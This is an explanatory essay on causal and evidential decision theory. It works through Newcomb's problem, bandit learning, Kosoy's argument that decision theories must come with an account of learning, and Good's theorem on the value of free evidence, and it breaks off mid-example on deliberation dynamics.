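# Causal and Evidential Decision Theory and the Problem of Learning

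## Two decision rules, Newcomb's problem, and what a learning agent is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will come of its choice. Philosophers in the field mostly agree that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to compute it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the utility the agent expects given that it performs them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected utility of what they would cause. The two rankings agree when an act correlates only with things it causes, but they can differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause.

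Either way, the agent needs a model of the world before it can rank its options. Critics of both theories, especially the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, object that the theories assume this model is given in exactly the form they require and ignore how an agent could learn it. Judging that objection requires precise statements of the two rules, an account of Newcomb's problem, on which they disagree, and some vocabulary for agents that learn.

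### The two formulas

An act is something the agent can do now. A state is a way the world might be that matters to the result. An act and a state together determine an outcome. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. Credence is the agent's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences.

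*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, uses a small example to show why the weights have to vary with the act. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She notices that she does better without studying whether she passes or fails, and concludes that she should not study. She forgets that studying makes passing more likely. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

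The evidential rule adjusts the weights by ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O), summed over the possible outcomes O.

Here P(O | A) is the agent's credence in O and A together, divided by its credence in A. It measures how strongly A is evidence for O, and A can be evidence for O without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although the first toss does not influence the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to motivate the rival rule.

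Causal decision theorists have written that rule in several ways. The philosopher David Lewis's version of 1981 is the most convenient:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

A dependency hypothesis is a full specification of how the outcomes the agent cares about depend causally on its acts, and V(A and K) is the expected utility of performing A if K is true. Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that this version and the other well-known ones agree under assumptions that hold in most textbook cases, so the choice between them makes little difference here.

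We can also compute the evidential value of an act by summing over the dependency hypotheses, as Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K). This differs from the CDT formula only in using P(K | A) instead of P(K). An evidential agent treats its own act as evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, while a causal agent leaves that evidence out when ranking acts because its act cannot affect which one is true.

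### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

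| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the 99% apply to one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The evidential sums are:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

An evidential agent takes one box because, by its calculation, doing so has a much higher expected payoff. With these payoffs, one-boxing stays ahead for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

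The causal calculation uses two dependency hypotheses. On the first, the opaque box is full and the agent gets the million whatever it does. On the second, the box is empty and no act will fill it. Let p be the agent's credence that the box is full.

- One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p.
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by exactly $1,000, whatever the value of p. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes whether it is confident that the opaque box is full, confident that it is empty, or unsure.

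Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly all previous players who took one box left with $1,000,000, while nearly all who took both left with $1,000. Defenders of two-boxing ask us to imagine an accomplice who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The accomplice would advise taking both boxes whatever was inside, so the agent may as well take both without hearing the advice. On their view, the rich one-boxers were lucky to be offered a full opaque box, and each passed up another $1,000. They also cite medical cases. Suppose that a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and that smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would then be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would not change whether one has it.

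A causal decision theorist can accept that if an agent knows in advance that it will meet the predictor, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition affects the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this concession and adds that the causal theorist may still call the act of one-boxing irrational when the agent has to choose. The debate has gone on for more than fifty years, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports no consensus in sight.

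Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's guess depends on that output, so an FDT agent takes one box.

### What the agent already knows

Both calculations were straightforward because the puzzle specifies every input. The agent knows the payoffs, which supply the utilities, and the predictor's accuracy, which supplies the conditional probabilities in the evidential sum. It also knows that the predictor has already acted, so the causal sum has only those two dependency hypotheses.

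An agent that had to learn these things for itself could not infer P(full | one box) = 0.99 and P(full | both boxes) = 0.01 just from a record of 99% correct guesses. Suppose that 99 of every 100 players take one box and that the predictor, who has no insight into anyone, guesses "one box" every time. The predictor will be right 99% of the time, but the box will always be full, and an evidential agent that knew this would take both boxes. The agent needs separate records for one-boxers and two-boxers, and some reason to think that its own case resembles theirs.

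The timing is even harder to establish from a record. A ledger of what each past player chose and won would look the same if there were no predictor and a hidden mechanism, 99% reliable, filled the opaque box at the moment a player reached for it alone. In that case, one-boxing would cause the million to be in the box, and CDT would rank one-boxing first. The agent in the puzzle knows which case it is in only because Nozick stipulated it.

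### Agents that learn

In each round, a learning agent performs an act and then receives an observation. Its history is the list of all its acts and observations so far. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does, possibly at random, after each possible history. Unlike a single act, a policy covers histories that the agent will never experience. The environment determines the probability of each next observation after every history that ends in an act.

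The agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete candidate environment, and a prior, which is its credence in each hypothesis before it has seen anything. After an observation, it multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales so that the credences again sum to 1. Simpler learners have no hypotheses and keep a running average of the reward each act has produced.

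In this setting, utility is usually represented by reward, a number that the agent receives each round and wants to accumulate. The sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so theorists usually discount later rewards, multiplying by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each round that passes. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. A dollar ten rounds away counts for about 35 cents now at γ = 0.9 and about 90 cents at γ = 0.99.

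A standard for grading a learner has to allow for its ignorance at the start. The usual standard is regret, the shortfall of the agent's reward from that of the best policy in some stated comparison class. The simplest example is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the study of such problems back to 1933. Suppose the left machine pays $1 on 60% of pulls and the right machine pays $1 on 40%, and the comparison class consists of two policies, "always left" and "always right". The best policy is "always left", which earns an expected 60 cents a round. An agent that always pulls right has an expected regret of 20 cents a round for as long as it plays. An agent that always pulls left has no expected regret, but only by luck, since it would have the same 20 cents of regret if the machines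 were swapped. An agent has learned the problem when its average regret goes to zero in both arrangements.

The obvious strategy, which is to try each machine once and then always pull the one with the better average so far, fails this test. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the left machine pays nothing on its trial and the right machine pays. The left machine's average then stays at zero while the right machine's stays above zero, so the agent never pulls left again. This possibility alone keeps the agent's expected regret at 3.2 cents a round or more in the long run. More rounds do not help, because the agent has stopped collecting the data that would correct its mistake. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts bandit problems, where the learner's choices determine which rewards it sees, with passive learning, where the data arrive regardless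 of what the learner does.

The agent can avoid this by continuing to try both machines, but less and less often. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins showed that this is enough for two machines, as *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2011) recounts. The agent reserves some rounds for each machine in advance, and in all other rounds it pulls the machine with the better average so far. The reserved rounds never run out, but their share of the total shrinks toward zero. The agent's long-run average reward then matches that of someone who knew the payout rates from the start. Suppose it reserves the rounds whose numbers are perfect squares and alternates between the machines on them. In a million rounds it reserves 1,000, of which 500 go to the worse machine. At 20 cents each, those 500 cost $100, or a hundredth of a cent per round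 averaged over the million. Better schedules exist. With A machines and T rounds, the best guarantee that holds for all payout rates is a total regret that grows like √(AT).

A Bayesian agent can also get stuck on the worse machine, even if it calculates correctly. Suppose the left machine now always pays $5, and the right machine either always pays $9 or always pays $2. If the agent's credence in the $9 is 0.4, one pull on the right has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = $4.80. Nobody is predicting the agent's choice, so the evidential and causal formulas give the same figure, and an agent that applies either of them to one pull at a time will pull left forever. If the right machine actually pays $9, the agent misses out on an extra $4 every round and never finds out.

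The agent can also compare whole policies, taking into account what it would learn. Trying the right machine once and then staying with the better machine has a discounted value of 4.80 + 1.80γ per round, compared with 5 for never trying it. The trial is worth making whenever γ is above 1/9, so even an agent with little patience would benefit from it.

So the same formula, with the same credences and utilities, gives opposite recommendations depending on whether the options are single acts or policies for an agent that expects to learn. In a bandit problem it is fairly clear which version an agent should use. It is less clear in Newcomb's problem, which is a single choice where the agent's learning is assumed and not explained. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the evidential formula does not address how an agent arrives at consistent initial credences. They also set aside how a causal agent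 builds its causal model from observation and experiment, and they call the corresponding question for FDT perhaps the largest open problem in its study. One may regard this as a division of labour, in which learning theorists supply the inputs and decision theorists say what to do with them. Or one may doubt that the work can be divided this way, because a rule for choosing may mean nothing until we say how an agent learns its inputs.

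## The argument that choosing cannot be separated from learning

Kosoy thinks choosing cannot be separated from learning. She gave her reasons in a 2019 comment on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Finnveden had complained that names like "CDT" and "FDT" cover loose families of theories, and that nobody had a formal theory that answers all the standard toy problems correctly. Kosoy objected to the project itself and called the whole approach confused. She wrote that academic philosophers and the researchers behind FDT treat learning a model of the world and deciding with that model as separate problems, then ignore the learning and assume that the model has the shape their theory needs.

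She makes related points in the discussion under Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learners turn feedback into better strategies, and in an online thread called *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*. Put together, her comments contain an argument with four premises:

1. Each decision theory requires the agent to have beliefs of a certain type.
2. The theories do not say how an agent could acquire beliefs of that type.
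3. A type of belief is meaningful only if there is an algorithm for learning beliefs of that type.
4. The model an agent learns may differ from the model that the narrator of a decision problem uses to describe it.

If all four are true, we cannot find out what a rational learner would do in Newcomb's problem just by applying a decision theory to the narrator's description.

### What each theory needs the agent to believe

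A belief type is the kind of object a theory uses as the agent's model of the world. Kosoy calls it a "type signature", a programming term for the kind of data a function accepts and returns. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* she assigns each theory one belief type.

| Theory | Belief type | What the agent believes in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | A probability distribution over acts and outcomes together | One-boxing and a full box nearly always go together |
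| CDT | A causal network | The prediction determines the contents, and the choice affects neither |
| FDT | A "logical" causal network | The output of the agent's decision procedure determines both the choice and the prediction |

A causal network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached. FDT's network also has arrows from the output of a procedure to everything that runs or predicts that procedure, and these arrows do not stand for physical influence.

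Kosoy's entry for CDT is a little narrow, because Lewis's formula uses credences over dependency hypotheses, so a causal agent can be unsure which network is correct. But each hypothesis already specifies what the agent's acts do and do not influence, and the agent still has to get that information from somewhere.

The three types also require an agent to learn different things. Suppose an agent has played 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem, taking one box in 500 and both boxes in the other 500. The opaque box was full in 495 of the one-box rounds and 5 of the two-box rounds. The agent can get the probabilities that EDT needs by dividing 495 by 500 and 5 by 500, provided it expects the next round to resemble the earlier ones. CDT also requires the agent to know whether its choice fills the box, which these counts, like the ledger of past players, do not show. FDT requires still more, because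 the agent would have to recognise that the predictor is running or modelling the agent's decision procedure. A participant in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* objects that we can interpret one physical system as computing many different functions. The participant adds that nobody has explained what it would mean for a function to have an output that it does not have.

So the demand for a learning algorithm is easiest for EDT to meet and hardest for FDT. Meeting it is still not trivial for EDT, because an agent that has never taken both boxes has no data on the outcomes of doing so.

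The theories do not explain how an agent acquires these beliefs, and few people would dispute this. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of FDT. Causal and evidential agents can revise their credences by Bayesian updating, but updating starts from hypotheses that the agent already has. Whether this omission is a fault depends on the argument's other premises. A book on navigation, for example, can explain how to plot a course on a chart without explaining how to survey a coastline.

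### Knowing the facts and having them in the right form

In a later exchange, Kosoy called CDT and EDT "too toyish" to represent the classical approach to agency, because they assume that the agent already knows how the world works and that its knowledge comes in the form that suits the theory. These two objections call for different answers, though people often treat them as one.

The complaint about facts is easier to answer, because both theories allow for uncertainty. Suppose the agent does not know whether the predictor is right 99% of the time or only guesses at random, and gives each possibility a credence of one half. An evidential agent can average the two accuracies, which gives 74.5%. The expected payoff is then $745,000 for one-boxing and $256,000 for two-boxing, so the agent still takes one box. A causal agent does not need the average, because it takes both boxes at any accuracy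 as long as it is sure that its choice does not affect the contents.

More uncertainty of this kind does not answer the complaint about form. A learning agent has a history of acts and observations, such as taking one box and finding a million, or taking both and finding a thousand. The history does not show which observations were effects of the agent's acts. To apply CDT, the agent needs a procedure that turns the history into dependency hypotheses, and the choice of procedure settles what CDT will recommend before the agent applies the formula. If the procedure treats every stable regularity between an act and what the agent sees next as causal, the agent will conclude that one-boxing fills the box, and CDT will recommend one-boxing. If the procedure assumes that the contents were already fixed, CDT will recommend taking both.

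FDT has the same difficulty. Someone in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* asked whether a computer could run the theory. Another participant said he had once made a version for problems written as formulas of provability logic, a formal language for statements about what can be proved. He added that this was a bit tautological, since anyone who has agreed to convert a decision problem into such formulas has already gone most of the way.

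### Can a belief be meaningful if nobody could learn it?

The argument depends mostly on the premise about learnability, which implies that the theories' inputs mean nothing until someone has supplied an account of learning. Without that premise, the missing account is a gap that someone else can fill. In her 2019 comment, Kosoy wrote that a type of world model is "only meaningful if it comes with an algorithm" for learning models of that type. In the thread under *The Credit Assignment Problem*, she argues that beliefs must be learnable because otherwise the agent could not have come up with them.

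She was answering a commenter who doubted that learning theory had much to offer here. The commenter pointed out that learning theorists usually study agents that observe their reward, whereas people can care about things they will never see. A woman who leaves money in trust for her great-grandchildren, for example, may believe that it will help them, though she will die before anyone can tell her whether it did. Her belief is still meaningful, so it would be wrong to require that an agent be able to check each of its beliefs.

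Kosoy requires only that the type of the belief be compatible with learning. She grants that parts of a belief may come from the prior and that the agent may be unable to learn them. The woman's belief meets this requirement because she has formed and tested many other beliefs about money and families.

Some concession of this sort is unavoidable. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the problems that led to Kosoy's alternative, points out that no agent can treat all environments as equally likely, or even as possible. It derives this from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no learner does well in every possible environment. Every learner therefore rules out some environments before it has any evidence against them.

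But this concession lets the causal theorist reply that if part of a belief can come from the prior, perhaps the causal part can. For example, an agent might be unsure whether it faces the predictor or the hidden mechanism that fills the box as a player reaches for it. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities for what the agent will find, so after each round it multiplies its credences in them by the same number. However many rounds it plays, the ratio between the two credences remains the same as in the prior.

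That ratio decides what a causal agent does. Let q be its credence in the mechanism. If the mechanism exists, one-boxing is better by 990,000 − 11,000 = $979,000. If the predictor exists, two-boxing is better by $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff when

979,000q > 1,000(1 − q),

which means when q is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent with a credence of 0.2% in the mechanism takes one box, an agent with 0.05% takes both, and no number of further rounds will bring them to agree.

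Kosoy could cite this in support of her premise, since a choice worth nearly a million dollars depends on a distinction that the agent's experience can never provide evidence about. A causal theorist could answer that the distinction is clearly meaningful, because the money either was in the box beforehand or was not. The agent could also get evidence beyond the rounds themselves by filming the inside of the box and watching the recording after each round. On the predictor hypothesis, the money would be there before the agent reached for the box, and on the mechanism hypothesis, it would appear as the agent reached. So whether an agent can learn a causal belief depends on what it can observe as well as on the type of belief.

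The causal theorist has the better argument about what the belief means. Saying that a claim is meaningless unless there is a way to find out whether it is true comes close to verificationism, a theory of meaning that most philosophers have given up. But Kosoy's argument requires only the weaker premise that an agent cannot follow advice that relies on beliefs it has no way of forming. With that premise, the argument shows that a decision theory without an account of learning is incomplete, but not that it is confused.

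### The narrator's model and the agent's model

Writers on Newcomb's problem often begin by saying that the predictor, often called Omega, can predict the agent. Kosoy remarks in the thread under *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this makes perfect sense to an outside observer but may be hard to formulate from the agent's own point of view. The observer can compare Omega's guesses with the agent's choices and report that they match. Before choosing, the agent treats both acts as open, and afterwards it sees only what it did and what it got, so it would have to discover the theory that Omega predicts it.

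Kosoy suggests treating this as a problem of translation, in which we ask what Alice, given her beliefs about the world, should expect Bob to learn. Suppose Alice is the narrator and Bob is a player who meets Omega every day. Alice knows that Omega fills the box in the morning and that Bob chooses in the afternoon. Bob sees only his choice, the contents of the box and his winnings. Alice should expect him to learn that a million dollars nearly always turns up when he takes one box. If he infers causes from regularities like this one, she should also expect him to conclude that taking one box makes the money appear. CDT recommends taking both boxes under Alice's model and one box under Bob's. Kosoy holds that ordinary trial-and-error learners end up one-boxing when the problem repeats, for much the same reason.

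This changes what a decision theorist has to explain. The theories disagree about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent performed a given act, whether or not it does. CDT and FDT each try to say what such claims should mean. Kosoy would let the agent assume it could perform either act, and would ask which counterfactuals the agent comes to believe once we translate the narrator's description into the agent's terms.

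Kosoy used the same reasoning against Demski in the comments under Finnveden's post. Demski had described a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent but is still likely to guess correctly the first time they meet. She asked how the agent knows the predictor is likely to be right. If the agent had met many such predictors, one after another, she said, it would again have learned a model in which one-boxing causes the predictor to cooperate.

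A simple rejoinder is that somebody could tell the agent. People who read Nozick's puzzle know about the predictor because Nozick tells them, and they already know about boxes, money and the order of events. An agent that had learned a language, some physics and whom to trust could adopt Alice's model without playing any rounds. Kosoy's premise still holds, since it is only that the two models may differ, but it no longer follows that an agent in Newcomb's problem must reason from Bob's model. The puzzle is therefore underdescribed. Anyone who uses it to test a theory of rational choice should say what the agent has experienced, because agents with different histories may reasonably believe different things about the box.

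### Two neighbouring complaints

This critique applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent could carry out the sums in the EDT and CDT formulas, but it would still need to get its dependency hypotheses from somewhere. The critique is therefore different from the common objection that real agents can only carry out these sums for a few possibilities. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski finds a related fault in AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment. He says that all its learning happens in a box labelled "epistemics", and that a decision-making unit that does not itself learn acts on the output. We can say little in favour of the resulting policy except that it is the best one according to the agent's own beliefs, which is trivial because the agent chose it on that basis.

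Another complaint is that decision theorists place the agent outside the world, when real agents are physical things that others can copy, inspect or damage. Kosoy's four premises do not mention this complaint. An agent outside the world that only exchanged acts and observations with it would have just as much to learn.

The two issues overlap in problems with predictors. Kosoy points out in her 2019 comment that an environment containing Omega is more complex than the agent, so standard learning methods guarantee little there. The agent may be unable to include the true environment among its hypotheses. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), she describes her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, as an attempt to analyse learning in that situation. But the demand that beliefs be learnable applies equally to an agent whose hypotheses include the true environment.

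### How far Demski agrees

Replying to the 2019 comment, Demski strongly agreed that learning should not be separated from decision theory. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he says he wants to replace "static" decision theory with a theory in which learning is fundamental. He thinks rationality should be about how an agent adjusts its position, and that it is not enough to describe the ideal position without explaining how the agent gets there.

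His essay also gives a reason to think that some separation is unavoidable. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance and then gets wet knows that her estimate was too low. A gambler at the two slot machines never sees what the other machine would have paid. Outcomes therefore show how to correct a prediction, but not whether a different act would have been better. An agent seems to need one part that learns to predict and another that uses the predictions to improve its acts. The predicting part also needs protection, or the agent might corrupt its own beliefs to make its choices look good.

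Demski finds this arrangement unsatisfying but suspects we are stuck with it. One commenter saw nothing wrong with it and compared his beliefs to a pocket calculator, a tool that does not have to share its owner's goals. Other commenters raised cases against the separation. One brought up REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns, and Demski granted that it looked like a plausible counterexample. Another noted that in learning with incomplete hypotheses, which give no probabilities for some features of the world, the rule for updating beliefs depends on the agent's utility function, so the separation fails. It may still be workable or even necessary in agents of more familiar designs, so the claim that the two problems "cannot be decoupled" is too strong if it covers how to build every agent.

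Demski also disagrees with Kosoy about what counts as experience. In the comments under Finnveden's post, they discuss an agent facing a predictor that learns from its past choices. The agent is so impatient that it values an extra $1,000 today more than all its later winnings. Kosoy says that this agent should take both boxes, since that serves its preferences. Demski agrees if the predictor's first guess is fixed. He disagrees if the predictor can study the agent's program before the first round, because an agent that predictably took one box would then do better from the start. The impatient agent can see this and regret being one that takes both boxes.

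When Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor was right, Demski answered that the agent could use its thinking time to practise on smaller problems of the same kind. Even without having met this predictor before, it might discover that early, predictable decisions lead to better results. Kosoy found the proposal reasonable enough to sketch a version of it in her own framework. Demski was less sure that the general problem was solved. He wrote that he hoped for a solution based on learning theory but did not yet know what it was.

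### Is the separation a harmless approximation?

Chris Leong, another commenter under Finnveden's post, questioned the step from the premises to the conclusion. He argued that someone can use a model that treats two problems as separate without having to claim that they are. For example, we can work out the volume of a sphere with a formula from calculus that treats space as infinitely divisible, without believing that it really is. The formula only has to work as an approximation.

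This reply works in many ordinary cases. An agent that has pulled each of two slot machines a thousand times can take its estimates of the payout rates as given and pull the one with the higher estimate. It loses very little by ignoring how it got them. Even early on, it can handle belief and choice in separate steps if it compares whole policies.

However, an approximation needs a limit on its error. Ignoring atoms causes little error for a real ball because atoms are tiny compared with the ball. Leong offers no similar limit for decision problems, and Newcomb's problem suggests that there is no general one. If we replace Alice's model with Bob's, CDT switches from two boxes to one, and players who make that switch go from winning an average of about $11,000 to about $990,000.

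A causal theorist will deny that the difference measures an error. On that view, Alice's model is accurate and the one-boxers were merely lucky. To call the separation a bad approximation here, Kosoy has to judge agents by what they earn over many rounds. Learning theorists routinely do that, but this standard is part of what defenders of CDT dispute.

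## How causal and evidential decision theory handle ignorance and new evidence

Causal theorists can answer Kosoy by pointing out that CDT never required an agent to know how the world works. Lewis's formula weights each dependency hypothesis by the agent's credence in it, and the agent can revise that credence after every observation. This is a stronger reply than saying that separating learning from choosing is a harmless approximation.

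### One rule, changing credences

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote a version of CDT that separates two kinds of uncertainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguishes factors that the agent's act cannot influence, K, from factors that it may influence, C:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A)].

The inner sum runs over the possible C and gives the expected utility of the act if the fixed background is K. The outer sum averages over the backgrounds that the agent considers possible. This is Lewis's formula with V(A and K) written out. The agent can be unsure both which K is true and what its act would lead to under a given K.

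Suppose that a woman would get pleasure worth 10 from smoking and that cancer would cost her 100. She has two explanations for why smokers get cancer more often. On K1, smoking raises her chance of cancer from 0.1 to 0.3. On K2, a gene causes both the urge to smoke and the cancer, and smoking itself changes nothing. (Strictly, K2 covers two dependency hypotheses, one on which she has the gene and one on which she lacks it. Smoking makes no difference to her chance of cancer on either, so we can treat them together.)

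If K1 is true, smoking gains her 10 and costs her 0.2 × 100 = 20. If K2 is true, it gains her 10 and costs nothing. With a credence of 0.6 in K1, CDT scores smoking against abstaining at

10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2,

so she should abstain. Now suppose she reads a study of identical twins, in each pair of which one twin smokes and the other does not. The smokers and their non-smoking twins got cancer equally often. She thinks this result had a probability of 0.2 if K1 is true and 0.7 if K2 is true. Her new credence in K1 is 0.6 × 0.2 divided by (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7), which is 0.3. The score becomes

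10 − 0.3 × 20 = +4,

and she should smoke. She used the same rule and the same utilities both times, and only her credences changed.

An evidential agent updates its credences in the same way, but the study may not change its choice. Suppose the gene is common enough among smokers that 30% of smokers and 10% of other people get cancer under both K1 and K2. Smoking is then equally strong evidence of cancer under both hypotheses, so EDT scores it at 10 − 20 = −10 whatever the woman's credence in K2. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* draws the same conclusion from a similar example and gives the usual defence of EDT, the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, the woman can notice whether she has the urge. Once she has taken that into account, smoking is no further evidence that she has the gene. EDT then gives the same scores as CDT, −2 before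 the study and +4 after it.

### When free evidence is worth having

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 gives an agent a reason to look for evidence. Suppose the agent can either choose an act now or first make an observation, without losing any utility by doing so, and then choose from the same acts. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, observing first has at least as much expected utility as choosing now, and more if the agent thinks the result might change its choice for the better. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

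The woman deciding whether to smoke can work this out before she reads the twin study. The table lists her credences and how smoking scores against abstaining after each possible result.

| Result of the study | Probability of the result | Credence in K1 afterwards | Score of smoking | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both twins get cancer equally often | 0.4 | 0.3 | +4 | Smoke |
| The smoking twins get more cancer | 0.6 | 0.8 | −6 | Abstain |

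If she decides now, she will abstain and score 0. If she reads the study first, she has a 40% chance of gaining 4 and will otherwise abstain, so her expected score is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

The general proof compares two quantities. Let E be a possible result of the observation, and EU(A | E) the expected utility of act A after that result.

- Choosing now is worth the largest value, among the available acts, of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E).
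- Observing first is worth Σ P(E) × (the largest value, among the available acts, of EU(A | E)).

An agent that observes first can choose the best act for each result, while an agent that chooses now must use the same act for every result. For each result, the best act is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen now, so the average value over all results is at least as high. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state instead of imposing one on the whole country.

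The proof assumes, among other things, that the observation leaves the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he had good reason to avoid hearing it.

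The possible results must also exclude one another, which is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and one hand. Someone who glances at it when the hand is at 53 can tell only that the hand is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 on an even number now looks worth about 67 cents, but it loses. The same happens at every odd position, and at every even position with a bet on an odd number. A person who would have declined all such bets without looking therefore knows in advance that looking will cost 60 cents.

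Whether the theorem holds also depends on the kind of beliefs the agent has. Graves (1989) extended it in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* to agents whose evidence makes a claim more probable without making it certain. But Bradley and Steele (2016) argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not hold for agents with imprecise credences, given the plausible decision theories for such agents.

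For EDT, Good's theorem fails even with precise credences and a perfectly clear observation. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about agents who look. An evidential agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, since it then knows the contents and its choice is no longer evidence about them. Looking is therefore a sign that the box is empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it does not, so it would pay almost $979,000 to keep the box closed. Good's proof assumes that the results have the same probabilities whether or not the agent observes them, but this agent thinks an empty box is much more likely if it looks.

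Skyrms argues that the theorem holds for CDT provided that the evidence doesn't affect how much the agent values any outcome and bears only on which K is true, not on what an act would lead to given K. Schwarz disputes this in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In one of his cases, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If the predictor expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected the agent not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent gives each prediction a credence of one half.

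Whether or not the agent looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw its choice. It will therefore take the black box if it looks and the white box if it does not. But a causal agent uses its present credences to decide whether to look, because looking cannot change what the predictor did. By those credences, the white box is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1, and the black box is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. The agent therefore refuses to look, even though looking is free.

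Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, had already traced the problem to symptomatic acts, which are evidence for a state they do not cause. Looking out of the window in Schwarz's case is such an act. When such evidence might influence a later choice, a causal agent may prefer not to use CDT for that choice, and if it knows that it will use CDT anyway, it may turn down free observations. Maher also showed that CDT never advises against a free observation if the agent can control its future choices. In Schwarz's case, an agent that could commit itself to the white box would expect $1 whether or not it looked, so it would have no reason to avoid the window.

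The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information. If Schwarz is right about his case, any such result has to exclude cases like it or allow agents to commit themselves. CDT still does better than EDT here, since an evidential agent will pay to stay ignorant even in Newcomb's problem with a free look inside the opaque box. When acts are not evidence of anything they do not cause, as in the choice between slot machines, both theories respect the value of information.

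Good's theorem does not imply that either kind of agent will explore, because it applies to cost-free evidence. A gambler usually has to give up some expected winnings to get evidence, by pulling a machine that looks worse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many later pulls the evidence could improve, which the theorem does not address.

### Learning from one's own deliberation

The agent at the window learns from its own decision to look. An agent can also learn from its own deliberation before it acts, because leaning towards an act is evidence that it will perform it. Models of this process are called deliberation dynamics.

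Skyrms gives the example of a demon who is good at predicting what the agent will do. There are two opaque boxes, and she has put money in whichever one she expects the agent not to take. That means $1,000 in box A if she expects it to take B, and $1,100 in box B if she expects it to take A. Suppose for simplicity that she is always right, and let x be the agent's credence that it will take A. The causal expected payoffs are then

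- Box A: 1,000 × (1 − x).
- Box B: 1,100 × x.

At x = 0.5, A is worth $500 and B is worth $550, so the agent leans towards B. But as it does, it becomes more confident that the demon expected B and put the money in A. When x has fallen to 0.4, A is worth $600 and B only $440. A and B are worth the same when x is 10/21, or about 0.48.

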